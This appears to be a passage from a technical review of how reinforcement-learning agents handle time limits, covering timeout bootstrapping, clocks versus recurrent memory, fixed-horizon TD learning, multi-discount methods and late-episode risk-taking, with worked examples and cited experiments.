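Many learners store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, which assumes that old records still show how the environment behaves. Pardo and colleagues argue that mishandled timeouts break this assumption, because how often a timeout appears to occur in a given state depends on the policy the learner was using when it stored the record.

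They tested the argument on a gridworld in which Zhang and Sutton had earlier found that a large replay buffer seriously harmed learning. The agent starts in a fixed cell, receives a reward of $-1$ for every step and has 200 steps to reach a goal. If the learner treats a timeout as a true ending, the last step before it has a target of $-1$, because no future value is added to the reward. A step into the goal has the same target. An unskilled agent that wanders until time runs out therefore fills the buffer with transitions that make cells far from the goal look as good as cells beside it. In a large buffer, these transitions remain long after the agent has improved.

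Pardo and colleagues reproduced the harm from large buffers over 30 seeds. When they let the learner bootstrap at timeouts, it learned much faster and buffer size had almost no effect. They did not repeat the test with a clock in the agent's input, although they expected this to solve the problem too.

### Why many agents do well without a clock

Standard agents have learned to play video games and control simulated robots without seeing the time, and Pardo and colleagues offer several reasons why. The limit may be so long that the agent hardly ever reaches it, as with the five-minute limit in a popular collection of Atari games. The observations may also contain clues to the time. For example, a robot that runs at a steady speed can tell roughly how long it has been running from the distance it has covered. The agent may rarely meet the same state at different times, so hiding the time causes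 little confusion. A low discount factor also helps, because it reduces the weight of anything that happens at the timeout. The turnpike property is another reason. In many tasks, the best action changes only in the last few steps, and an agent that gets those wrong loses little.

In the largest test of how much timeouts matter in practice, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots to compare over 50 design choices. Treating a timeout differently from a true ending made no visible difference to performance, while the discount factor mattered a great deal. They attributed the lack of difference to the 1,000-step limit and advised against special handling when limits are that long.

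This result fits with the 2018 experiments better than it first appears to. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied the update at the timeout and did not give any agent the remaining time. They also scored each agent by its average performance over all of training, which gives little weight to a gap that opens late, as the one between the PPO agents did. In the robot tasks where Pardo and colleagues found that the handling of timeouts made a large difference, training episodes lasted 200 or 300 steps. It seems that with a limit of 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a learner can usually ignore timeouts without doing much worse. The results don't support the same conclusion for short episodes or undiscounted returns.

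### Memory as a substitute for a clock

An agent that remembers its past can count its steps and, if the time limit is fixed, work out how much time remains. Most experiments that test whether agents learn to do this use recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. The most common type is the LSTM (long short-term memory).

Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, gave agents a test designed for people and monkeys. Two flashes appear on a screen, 10 to 100 frames apart, and the agent must wait equally long before moving its gaze to a target. An LSTM agent did this almost perfectly, even for intervals it had not seen in training. Its internal activity rose steadily between the flashes, then fell at the same rate and returned to its starting level when the time was up. The agent did just as well when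 the LSTM's weights were random and stayed fixed during training, so a recurrent network may supply a usable time signal without learning one.

An agent with no internal memory also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. After the first flash it moved its gaze along a fixed path, so the position of its gaze indicated how much time had passed. Deverett and colleagues compare this to rats that time an interval by going through a routine of movements. An agent may therefore be able to track time even if neither its input nor its network appears to contain a clock.

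Recurrent networks keep time in more than one way. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM agent to mark every fourth frame of a video. Its units developed oscillations with a period of four frames, and the agent still kept time when the video was blank. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) examined an agent built on a newer type of recurrent network. It found that 21% of the units were time cells, which respond at particular moments of a delay, and that the activity of another 62% rose or fell steadily.

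All of these tasks rewarded accurate timing. In *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026), an agent plays a cooking game in which it puts an onion in an oven and gets soup after between 4 and 24 steps, with no sign of when the soup is ready. Only delivering the soup earns a reward, and trying the oven too early carries no penalty. A network without recurrence kept trying the oven from the start until it opened, which is a good solution. Recurrent networks with 125 or 256 memory units tended to wait, and waited longer when the soup took longer. Those with eight units did so less reliably. *Modulation of temporal decision-making in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025) similarly reports that an agent with its LSTM layer removed still completed its task but no longer kept time.

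This ability has limits. In a harder version of the game, several ovens started at different moments, and the agent had to judge whether each had run for a short or a long time. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases with two ovens and about 25% with three. These studies also used intervals of at most about a hundred steps, so they do not establish that an agent can learn to count to 1,000.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) is the closest recent test of the value of a clock in a task with a time limit. An agent has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball in a small grid world, and it can see only the area just in front of it. The reward for success shrinks with every step. In the first round of experiments, an LSTM agent beat a network without memory by 25 percentage points. But the LSTM could also count steps and was almost four times as large, so this result is not clear evidence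 that remembering what is out of view helps.

Reveron-Fonseca therefore trained further agents and tested them on 64 new maps. A network without memory that was as large as the LSTM and received the time step came within 3.3 points of it. Without the time step, the same network did no measurably better than the small one. When given the time step, the small network and an LSTM whose internal state was erased at every step each came within about 5 points of the ordinary LSTM. A linear formula could recover the time step from the trained LSTM's state, but not from its observations. Most of the apparent benefit of memory came from knowing the time. This is one small task, and Reveron-Fonseca added several of the comparisons after seeing early results, but the comparison between the LSTM and the large network with the time step was planned in advance.

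The gap cannot be due to conflicting targets at the timeout, because every agent in this study bootstrapped there. The shrinking reward still made the value of each view depend on the time. The clock may also have helped by allowing an agent without memory to follow a schedule, such as turning around for the first few steps and then walking forward. Pardo and colleagues note that when the start is fixed and nothing happens by chance, an agent can rely on the time alone and ignore its surroundings, which they see as potentially easier to learn. Relying on the time alone is a risk if the surroundings later change. The *Gym Wrappers* page in the documentation for SB3-Contrib, a popular code library, describes a tool that adds the remaining time to an agent's observations. Its test mode holds this number at zero so that the user can check whether the agent has merely learned a fixed sequence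 of actions.

A built-in step count is less useful when the limit varies, which is one reason some designers supply the remaining time. *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a robot-control method by Jia and Chen in which the policy receives the remaining time as an input, so that an operator can make a trained robot arm work faster or slower.

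## How can an agent learn a value for each amount of time left?

An agent that knows how much time is left still has to learn what each state is worth at each time step. The most direct method is to keep a separate table of values for every time step, as Pardo and colleagues did in their gridworld. With 100 states, four actions and a limit of 1,000 steps, the agent then has to estimate 400,000 values instead of 400.

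Learning a separate value for each amount of time left is worth the extra effort when the environment itself changes during the episode. In Chen and Allen's gridworld, whose rules vary over time, Q-learning with a time index found the best route and ordinary Q-learning did not. If the environment works the same way throughout, less demanding methods are available.

### Where to put the clock

A designer can give a neural network the remaining time as one extra input, as Pardo and colleagues did with PPO. The network stays the same size however long the episode is, and what it learns at one time carries over to nearby times. This helps when values change gradually, but it can make learning harder when the best action changes suddenly. For example, if the input runs from $-1$ to 1 over 1,000 steps, it changes by only 0.002 per step. In a Last Moment problem of that length, the network has to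 switch from staying to jumping in response to a change that small.

The clock should show the remaining time when episodes vary in length. Suppose the packing machine works three-hour shifts on some days and five-hour shifts on others. A controller that sees only the elapsed time cannot tell, in the third hour, whether to switch to overdrive. If it sees the remaining time, it can, and whatever it learns about the last three hours of a long shift also applies to a short one. If the environment also follows a schedule, for example if crates always run short after the second hour, the controller needs the elapsed time as well.

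A state that includes the exact time may still be incomplete. In *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent's final score depended on both the time it took and the total reward it collected. Adding the time step to a Q-learning table improved the results, but the agent still couldn't distinguish between two visits to the same place at the same time step with different reward totals. Adding the total as well would have made the table too large to learn.

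With PPO and its relatives, the designer can also give the clock to the value function alone. These methods change the policy after each action $a$ in proportion to

$$\big(G - b(s,h)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $G$ is the return that followed, $b(s,h)$ is the estimated value of state $s$ with $h$ steps left, and the last factor is the direction that makes $a$ more likely. The estimate can depend on $h$ without biasing the average update, because it is the same for every action and the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1:

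$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s,h)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = b(s,h)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0$$

Learning a value for each amount of time left reduces noise. In the undiscounted pole-balancing task, a constant estimate of 500 makes early actions appear up to 500 points better than expected and late ones up to 500 points worse, though all were equally good. With a clock, the estimate becomes $b = h$ and the difference disappears. Tucker and colleagues got their improvement from this kind of change to the value function.

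A policy trained this way needs no clock when it is used, so it suits tasks where the best action doesn't depend on the time. But it cannot solve the Last Moment problem.

### One observation, every deadline

If the packing machine is known to work the same way all day, an agent can use one observed hour to update its values for one, two and three hours left. Harada's $Q_T$-learning algorithm reuses observations in this way. According to Pardo and colleagues, it differs from their own approach mainly because it can consider several moments at once, which is valid only if rewards and transitions don't depend on the time. They chose to let both vary with time, so each observation updates the value for only one moment.

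In its simplest form, the idea is to take one observed step, from state $s$ through action $a$ to reward $r$ and next state $s'$, and move every estimate $Q^h(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{h-1}(s', a') \qquad \text{for } h = 1, 2, \dots, T$$

The superscript is the number of steps left, not a power. A network that takes the remaining time as an input can do much the same by training on the same step several times, each with a different value for the remaining time.

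Harada also pointed out that once the model includes time, actions can take a random amount of it. In the example of the two kinds of job, a job that lasts $d$ minutes takes the worker from $h$ minutes left to $h-d$.

### Fixed-horizon temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning covers methods that bootstrap from one step to the next. In *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019) used it to learn a separate value function for each horizon, even for tasks without a time limit, mainly to make learning stable.

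Let $V^h(s)$ be the learner's estimate of the reward over the next $h$ steps from state $s$ under a fixed policy. As in backward induction, $V^0(s) = 0$ in every state. After each step, the learner updates every horizon from 1 up to the longest, $H$:

$$V^h(S_t) \leftarrow V^h(S_t) + \alpha\Big[R_{t+1} + \gamma\,V^{h-1}(S_{t+1}) - V^h(S_t)\Big]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each estimate moves towards its target. Richard Sutton described the procedure in 1988 but did not test it, because it takes $H$ updates per step. De Asis and colleagues argue that this is less of an obstacle now that computers can do the updates in parallel.

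For the packing machine at normal speed, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a step size of 1 and every estimate starting at zero, the first four hours go as follows:

| After hour | $V^1$ | $V^2$ | $V^3$ | Ordinary TD estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 3.44 |

$V^1$ depends only on observed rewards, so its target never moves. Once $V^1$ has settled, the target for $V^2$ is fixed too, and then the target for $V^3$. The ordinary estimate is built from its own previous value and keeps rising towards 10. Until the correct values have spread up from the shortest horizon, the longest horizon makes the same updates as ordinary TD learning. De Asis and colleagues therefore conjectured that the fixed-horizon method never needs more data than the ordinary one. In a test on a random walk with 19 states and horizons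 up to 100, its error approached that of ordinary TD learning as the horizon grew but did not exceed it.

### Why self-reference can be dangerous

A learner that stores its values in a table can safely bootstrap, or update its estimates using its own estimates, because the discount shrinks the error at every pass. With function approximation, the learner computes all its values from a shared set of weights, as a neural network does, so changing the value of one state changes others. If it also bootstraps and trains off-policy, on data that a different policy collected, its estimates can grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual name for this combination, the deadly triad, and notes that the deep Q-network (DQN), which runs Q-learning on a neural network, uses a replay buffer and a target network to keep learning stable. A target network is an older copy of the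 network that supplies the targets and changes only occasionally.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a small example. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. The learner has a single weight $\theta$ and estimates the values of states 1 and 2 as $\theta$ and $2\theta$. Every reward is zero, so the correct weight is $\theta = 0$. The discount factor is 0.99, and 99% of the data come from state 1.

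In state 1, the estimate is $\theta$ and the target is $0.99 \times 2\theta = 1.98\theta$, so each update raises the weight by $0.98\theta$ times the step size. This also raises the target, which depends on the same weight. Updates in state 2 lower the weight by $0.04\theta$ times the step size, but they are rare. On average, each update raises the weight by about $0.97\theta$ times the step size. With a step size of 0.1, a weight that starts at 1 passes 10,000 after about 100 updates.

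Now give each horizon its own weight, $\theta_h$, with $\theta_0 = 0$. The average update becomes

$$\theta_h \leftarrow \theta_h + \alpha\,\big(2.00\,\theta_{h-1} - 1.03\,\theta_h\big)$$

The weight $\theta_1$ shrinks steadily to zero, since nothing pushes it up. Then $\theta_2$ does the same, and so on up the chain. De Asis and colleagues give the general form of the argument for linear function approximation, where each value is a weighted sum of a state's features. Put the features of the states in a matrix $\Phi$, how often each state occurs in the data in a diagonal matrix $D$, and the transition probabilities in $P$. Whether the weights settle depends on a matrix $A$:

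$$A_{\text{ordinary}} = \Phi^\top D\,(I - \gamma P)\,\Phi \qquad\qquad A_{\text{fixed-horizon}} = \Phi^\top D\,\Phi$$

The weights converge if the matrix is positive definite, which is the matrix equivalent of a number being positive. The fixed-horizon matrix is positive definite whenever no feature is redundant and the data cover the states. The ordinary matrix may not be when the data come from another policy. In the example, the ordinary matrix is $-0.97$ and the fixed-horizon matrix is 1.03.

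Stable learning can still produce inaccurate values. In the same example, a lasting error in one horizon's weight produces an error about 1.94 times as large in the next, so ten horizons multiply it by about 760. Convergence is guaranteed because the errors die out at the shortest horizons first, but the values for longer horizons can be far off until then.

### What a finite horizon costs

A learner can also use a fixed horizon as a stand-in for an endless one. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size and $\gamma$ is below 1, the true values differ by at most

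$$\big|v^h(s) - v(s)\big| \le \frac{\gamma^h R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

This bound is the most that the ignored rewards could add up to, and a reward of $R_{\max}$ at every step reaches it exactly. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, infinite-horizon values can be as high as 100. A horizon of 64 steps can be off by up to 53, and the horizon must be at least 459 steps for the bound to fall below 1.

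Such horizons mean many updates per step, but a learner that only evaluates a fixed policy can skip most of them. In $n$-step learning, the target adds up $n$ observed rewards before it bootstraps:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k R_{t+k+1} + \gamma^n\,V^{h-n}(S_{t+n})$$

The learner then needs only the horizons $n, 2n, 3n$ and so on up to $H$. Each step takes $n-1$ additions and $H/n$ updates, for a total of $n - 1 + H/n$ operations. With $H = 64$, the total is lowest at $n = 8$, which takes 15 operations instead of 64. With $H = 1{,}000$ and $n = 25$, it is 64 instead of 1,000. In a small grid world with a horizon of 32, De Asis and colleagues found that longer sums of observed rewards did better early in training, but one-step updates eventually caught up.

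### Why the shortcut fails when the agent chooses its actions

De Asis and colleagues use fixed-horizon Q-learning to learn the best actions instead of evaluating given ones. It moves each $Q^h$ towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action according to $Q^{h-1}$, as in the shared update above. Each horizon has its own best policy, so the $n$-step shortcut doesn't work. The learner can estimate the packing machine's best three-hour total directly from three observed rewards only if the machine ran at normal speed in the second hour and in overdrive in the third, because those are the best actions with two hours and one hour left. To check this, the learner needs $Q^2$ and $Q^1$, the estimates that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

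The problem is worst for short horizons. De Asis and colleagues generated 1,000 random 8-by-8 grids and computed the best action in every cell for each horizon up to 64. The best action differed from the 64-step choice mostly at the shortest horizons, as expected from the turnpike property. They suggest learning the first few horizons one step at a time and then skipping ahead, but did not test this. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) describes a related problem in learning from stored data. Backups over a fixed number of steps make the estimates more stable, but they obscure short-range decisions and can lead to a poor policy.

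For a fixed policy, the difference $V^h - V^{h-1}$ is the expected discounted reward at exactly the $h$-th step, so the learner can tell when rewards will arrive as well as their total. This doesn't hold for optimal values, because the best policy can change with the number of steps left. For example, without discounting, an intact machine is worth 5 crates with three hours left and 4 with two. The difference is 1, but the best three-hour plan packs 3 crates in its third hour.

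### What the convergence theorems assume

De Asis and colleagues prove two theorems about fixed-horizon Q-learning. In the one for linear function approximation, the weights converge with probability 1. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that features are bounded and not redundant, and that step sizes shrink at a suitable rate ($\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty$ and $\sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$). It also assumes that the policy collecting the data stays fixed, tries every action, and leads to the same long-run mix of states from any start, and that the average update meets a technical smoothness condition.

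The most demanding assumption concerns the order in which the horizons settle. If $Q_e^h$ is the function that horizon $h$ should converge to, then throughout learning

$$\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\max_{a'} Q^{h}(s',a') - \max_{a'} Q_e^{h}(s',a')\big)^2\Big] < \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q^{h+1}(s,a) - Q_e^{h+1}(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

In words, each horizon's estimates must be closer to their final values than the next longer horizon's are to theirs, apart from a factor of $\gamma$. De Asis and colleagues find this plausible because short horizons rely less on other estimates, and they point out that a comparable theorem for ordinary Q-learning requires data from a policy already close to the best one. But the condition concerns the course of learning rather than the task, so nobody can check it in advance. It can also fail by chance if a longer horizon reaches its final values first.

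The other theorem covers function approximators in general, including neural networks. It requires the approximator to be $\delta$-strong, meaning that its training procedure can always fit any target function to within an error of $\delta$ in a finite number of steps. Training on a horizon must also stop once a further step would bring less than some minimum improvement $c$, and the targets must change smoothly with the weights. Each horizon then converges to within $\delta$ of its target. The proof is by induction on the horizon, starting from $V^0$. If a horizon's current target is within $\varepsilon$ of its final one, a step that improves the fit to the current target by $c$ improves the fit to the final target by more than $c - 2\varepsilon$. Once $\varepsilon$ is below $c/2$, every step improves the fit to the final target by at least a fixed positive amount, so there can be only finitely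 many steps.

De Asis and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are not in general $\delta$-strong for small $\delta$, because training can get stuck, and that programmers don't usually check for progress after every step. The errors can also add up. If each horizon adds an error of at most $\delta$ in any state and there is no discount, the values for 64 steps may be off by up to $64\delta$, because each horizon's values are learned from those of the horizon below it.

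### Three tests

De Asis and colleagues tested the stability of the fixed-horizon method on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem from 1995 on which ordinary off-policy TD learning diverges. Every reward is zero, so every value should be zero. With horizons up to 100 and a discount factor of 0.99, the method converged to the right values in all 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps. The weights for the longest horizon swung widely at first because all horizons started from the same weights, which made early updates resemble those of ordinary TD learning.

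In the slippery maze, a random action replaces the agent's choice 75% of the time, and every step gives a reward of -1. The shortest path to the exit takes 14 steps, but the best policy needs about 62 on average. De Asis and colleagues compared horizons of 8, 16, 32 and 48 steps without discounting, measuring the average episode length over the first 100 episodes in 100 runs. A horizon of 16 did considerably better than 32 or 48, and 8 did badly.

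A horizon of 8 fails because, from any cell more than eight steps from the exit, every action leads to a total of exactly $-8$, so the agent has no reason to prefer one direction. A horizon of 16 just covers the shortest path from the start. De Asis and colleagues attribute its advantage over longer horizons to noise, since rewards far in the future vary widely when most moves are random. The score covers only the first 100 episodes, so it measures how quickly an agent learns a usable policy, and the longer horizons might have done better with more training.

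The largest test was LunarLander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. The fixed-horizon agent used one network with shared layers and a separate output for each horizon up to 64. De Asis and colleagues compared it with DQN over 30 runs of 500,000 frames, with neither agent using a target network. The fixed-horizon agent improved more steadily and varied much less between runs. Without a discount, DQN diverged immediately. Adding a target network slowed the fixed-horizon agent and helped DQN slightly, but DQN remained well behind.

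These results don't show that stability alone was responsible. The argument about separate weights doesn't apply to shared layers, where an update to one horizon also changes the others. De Asis and colleagues suggest that predicting 64 quantities may also have helped the network learn more useful features. In a later dissertation, De Asis (2024) presents fixed-horizon prediction as a way to avoid off-policy instability in any problem setting, including tasks without a time limit.

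### Receding or counting down

In all of these control experiments, the agent chose actions using the values for its longest horizon. On LunarLander, it picked the action with the highest $Q^{64}$ at every step, even the last. It therefore acted as if 64 steps always remained, which is called a receding horizon.

The same estimates support a different rule. An agent with a time limit can use $Q^h$ when it has $h$ steps left, then $Q^{h-1}$, and finish on $Q^1$. If the estimates are correct, this is the backward-induction policy, which no other plan can beat. The two rules differ only in which output the agent consults, but this can decide whether it solves the task:

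| Rule for choosing actions | Crates in a three-hour shift | Score in a ten-step Last Moment problem |
|---|---|---|
| Count down: $Q^h$ with $h$ steps left | 5 | 1 |
| Always the longest horizon ($Q^3$ or $Q^{10}$) | 3 | 0 |
| Always the shortest horizon ($Q^1$) | 3 | −8 |

In the Last Moment problem, the best ten-step plan is to wait nine steps and then jump. A receding-horizon agent takes the first step of this plan, which is to wait, and then makes the same plan again, so it never jumps. Its estimate for state A stays at 1, although it collects nothing. This isn't a learning error, because $Q^{10}$ is the correct value for an agent that goes on to use $Q^9$, $Q^8$ and so on, but this agent uses $Q^{10}$ at every step.

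The right rule depends on what the time limit is for. The agent should count down in a task that really stops at $T$. In a task without a natural end, a receding horizon is the sensible choice, because counting down would make the agent sacrifice later rewards for a deadline that doesn't exist. If rewards are discounted and the horizon is long enough, the action it gives is also optimal for the endless task, by the turnpike theorem.

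An agent does not need to learn a separate value function for all $T$ horizons. If the best action stops changing beyond some horizon $H$, the agent can use $Q^H$ whenever $H$ or more steps are left, then $Q^{H-1}$, $Q^{H-2}$ and so on. For a Last Moment problem of 1,000 steps, two value functions are enough. Skipping horizons in between is riskier, since an agent with values for only 8, 16 and 24 steps has no value function for when five steps remain.

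*Fast Non-Episodic Finite-Horizon RL with K-Step Lookahead Thresholding* (Xu and Gan, 2026) combines a short lookahead with a clock in another way. The agent has only one run, which ends at a fixed time. It learns values for the next $K$ steps instead of estimating returns all the way to the end. It selects an action only if the action's estimated value exceeds a threshold that changes over time, so the clock affects the choice even though the lookahead stays the same length.

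### Learning with many discounts at once

Another way to learn about several timescales is to vary the discount factor. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, trained a network with one output per discount factor on top of shared layers. A weighted sum of these outputs gives values under other kinds of discounting. Hyperbolic discounting, for example, weights a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+kt)$, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. It is a mixture of ordinary discounts:

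$$\frac{1}{1+kt} = \int_0^1 w(\gamma)\,\gamma^t\,d\gamma, \qquad w(\gamma) = \frac{1}{k}\,\gamma^{1/k-1}$$

Fedus and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over a limited set of discount factors. They were interested in such weightings because of uncertainty about when an episode will stop.

They added the method to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari games, and it improved on the original in 14 of 19 games. A version that learned all the outputs but chose its actions with a single ordinary discount did almost as well. The gain therefore seems to come from learning many predictions at once, which improves the shared layers, rather than from acting on a mixture of horizons. With only three runs per game, small differences between the versions would be hard to detect. The finding also makes De Asis and colleagues' suggestion about LunarLander more plausible.

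Discounted values and fixed-horizon values are closely related. If $v^h$ is the undiscounted value of a fixed policy over $h$ steps, then

$$v_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{h=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{h-1}\,v^h(s)$$

so a discounted value is an average over all horizons, with less weight on the longer ones. For the packing machine at normal speed, $v^h = h$, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the average is 10, as before.

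Recovering fixed-horizon values from discounted ones is much harder than the reverse. Suppose rewards can arrive only in the next three steps. To find the first step's reward from values at discounts of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, a learner has to multiply those values by 209, $-445.5$ and 237.5 and add the results. An error of 0.01 in each value could put the answer off by almost 9. Fixed-horizon learning estimates the same quantity directly as $V^1$. Values at several discounts are therefore a poor substitute for a value for each amount of time left, and they still have the problem that each estimate bootstraps from itself.

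A fixed mixture of discounts has the same weakness as a receding horizon. Under hyperbolic discounting with $k = 1$, rewards one and two steps away have weights of $1/2$ and $1/3$ at the start of an episode. Ten steps in, the original objective gives the next two rewards nearly equal weights of $1/12$ and $1/13$, but an agent with a fixed mixture uses $1/2$ and $1/3$ at every step. To keep to the original objective at time $t$, the agent would have to multiply the weight on each discount factor $\gamma_i$ by $\gamma_i^t$, which requires a clock. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) contrasts the unchanging value function of Fedus and colleagues with the time-dependent one that general discounting requires. According to the paper, the mixture's approximation introduces an error that backward induction avoids, but it works in endless tasks and helps a network learn better features.

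Recent work has mostly tried to choose the mixture automatically. *Q($\gamma_H$)* (2026) uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to guide how it mixes horizons. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) learn a separate table of action values for each discount factor and train a small network to weight the tables differently in each state. They motivate this with a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then $-50$. The right branch is better only for discount factors between about 0.28 and 0.72.

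At the fork, the left branch is better with one step left, by 10 to 0. With two steps left, the right branch is better, by 50 to 10, because the episode ends before the penalty. With three or more, the left is better again. An agent with a fixed discount factor takes the same branch every time, so it chooses the wrong one for some deadlines, whatever the factor.

Samiei and colleagues tested their agent on three grid tasks in succession, each with a maximum score of 40. Over 10 runs it scored between 36 and 40, about as well as the best single discount factor for each task. In every run the agent learned to fetch the last task's 36-point jackpot, which vanished after 2,116 steps, but it collected the remaining 4 points less reliably. In five of the runs it put most weight on discount factors that did worse when used alone. The researchers suspect that too little time was left after the jackpot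 to collect everything else. The weights depend on the state, which in these experiments is only the agent's position and direction, so the agent cannot switch to a shorter horizon as its time runs out.

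## Why do agents take reckless actions just before the end?

An agent that tracks its remaining time may take risks in its last few steps that it avoided earlier. One reason is that it has little future reward left to lose and no time to try again, so a dangerous action can have the highest expected reward. The other applies to tasks where only passing a threshold score matters. In these tasks, an agent that is about to fall short gains from any gamble that might get it past the threshold.

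### When there is nothing left to lose

Pardo and colleagues built a small task, the Queue of Cars, in which the agent drives a car stuck in slow traffic nine slots from an exit. At each step, the agent can wait its turn or overtake. Waiting moves the car forward one slot 50% of the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time, but 10% of the time it causes a collision that ends the episode. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise.

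Suppose the car is one slot from the exit. With one step left, waiting succeeds 50% of the time and overtaking succeeds 80% of the time. With two steps left, an agent that waits but doesn't advance can still overtake on the last step, so waiting is worth $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.90$. Overtaking is worth only $0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88$, because the agent gets a second try only in the 10% of cases where it neither advances nor crashes.

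| Steps left | Chance of reaching the exit if the agent waits now | Chance if it overtakes now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.895 |

If $V$ is the value of still being in the last slot after this step, overtaking is better when $0.8 + 0.1V > 0.5 + 0.5V$, or $V < 0.75$. The car loses $V$ if it crashes but keeps it after an unsuccessful wait. At the last step $V$ is zero, so a car stuck in traffic scores the same as a crashed one, and overtaking is better.

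The same calculation shows that an agent further from the exit should start taking the risk earlier. Two slots away, it should overtake when fewer than four steps remain. The threshold rises to five steps at three slots away and eight steps at five slots away. *R2L* (2025) reports a similar pattern for an agent that has to cross a network within a time budget. With little time, the agent took the fastest route, and with more time it sometimes chose a longer but more reliable one. The budget at which reliability stopped improving was larger for starting points further from the destination.

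In experiments by Pardo and colleagues, a PPO agent that received the remaining time learned to choose optimally based on that time and its distance from the exit. Standard PPO could learn only a fixed mixture of the two actions for each slot, and the mixture it learned depended on the random seed. With three steps left in the last slot, even the best fixed mixture reaches the exit only about 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the best time-aware policy.

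### The Hopper's final leap

In the Queue of Cars, waiting too long is as bad as crashing, whereas the Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot from the earlier experiments, can act recklessly because the bad consequence comes after the episode ends. Its reward depends on how far forward it travels, and an episode ends early if its body drops too low. Pardo and colleagues trained it with a limit of 300 steps. The time-aware agent hopped normally for most of the episode, then threw itself forward just before the timeout, a move they compare to a photo finish. The robot would generally have fallen if the simulation had continued.

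A robot that falls in the middle of an episode loses all the distance it could still have covered. If it leaps at the end and falls after step 300, it loses nothing and gains the extra distance from the leap. The time-unaware agent did not learn to leap because it could not tell the last hop from the others, and leaping every time would have ended its episodes early. An agent would have the same incentive to act recklessly if the harm after the episode fell on other people.

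*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, a 2025 paper, analyses a related case, in which an agent has a limited budget and must stop when the budget runs out. A coin toss that wins 30 or loses 40 loses 5 on average, but an agent with only 10 left can lose at most 10, so it gains 10 on average. A bankrupt agent also loses everything it could have earned later, which is a reason to be careful. The paper proves that the limit on losses outweighs this when the horizon is short and the budget small, so a rational agent seeks risk. With a long horizon and a large budget, the agent avoids it.

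### Playing for a threshold

Suppose an agent needs two points to pass a test. At each step it can take a sure point or a 30% chance of two points. The gamble brings in only 0.6 points on average, so an agent that maximises its expected score never takes it, however little time is left. An agent that maximises its chance of passing sometimes should:

| Points so far | Steps left | Chance of passing after taking the sure point | Chance after gambling |
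|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

With two steps left, the agent can reach its target of two points by taking the sure point twice. If it has one step left and no points, the sure point isn't enough and only the gamble can succeed. If it already has one point, it should take the sure point. The best action therefore depends on both the score and the time left, so the agent needs both in its input.

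McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, worked out the best policy for a simplified game of robot soccer lasting 120 steps. At each step, a team can play in a balanced way (a 5% chance of scoring and a 5% chance of conceding), attack (25% and 50%) or defend (1% and 2%). Attacking and defending both lose goals on average, so balanced play has the best expected goal difference at every step. A team that always uses it wins 44.2% of its games and loses 44.2%. The best policy attacks when the team is well behind and defends when it is well ahead, and it switches at smaller margins as time runs out. It wins about 50% of games and loses 35%.

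Most of the benefit comes from late in the game. McMillen and Veloso also tested a method that took less computation and ignored the threshold until 80 steps remained. Over 60 randomly generated games, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, it averaged 0.161, compared with 0.170 for the exact solution.

The gamble can also come early. Anselmi and Gaujal (2026), in *Can a Weaker Player Win?*, describe a chess player who wins 45% of games and loses 55% when attacking. When defending, she wins 10%, loses 15% and draws the rest, so she is the weaker player in either style. In a two-game match she should attack first, then defend if she won and attack again if she lost. Her chance of winning the match is then $0.45 \times (0.10 + 0.75) = 0.3825$, which is 0.08 higher than her chance of losing it, $0.55^2 = 0.3025$. This advantage depends on the match being short. Anselmi and Gaujal prove that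 if she loses on average in both styles, and defending cannot guarantee a draw, she will almost certainly lose a long enough match whatever she does.

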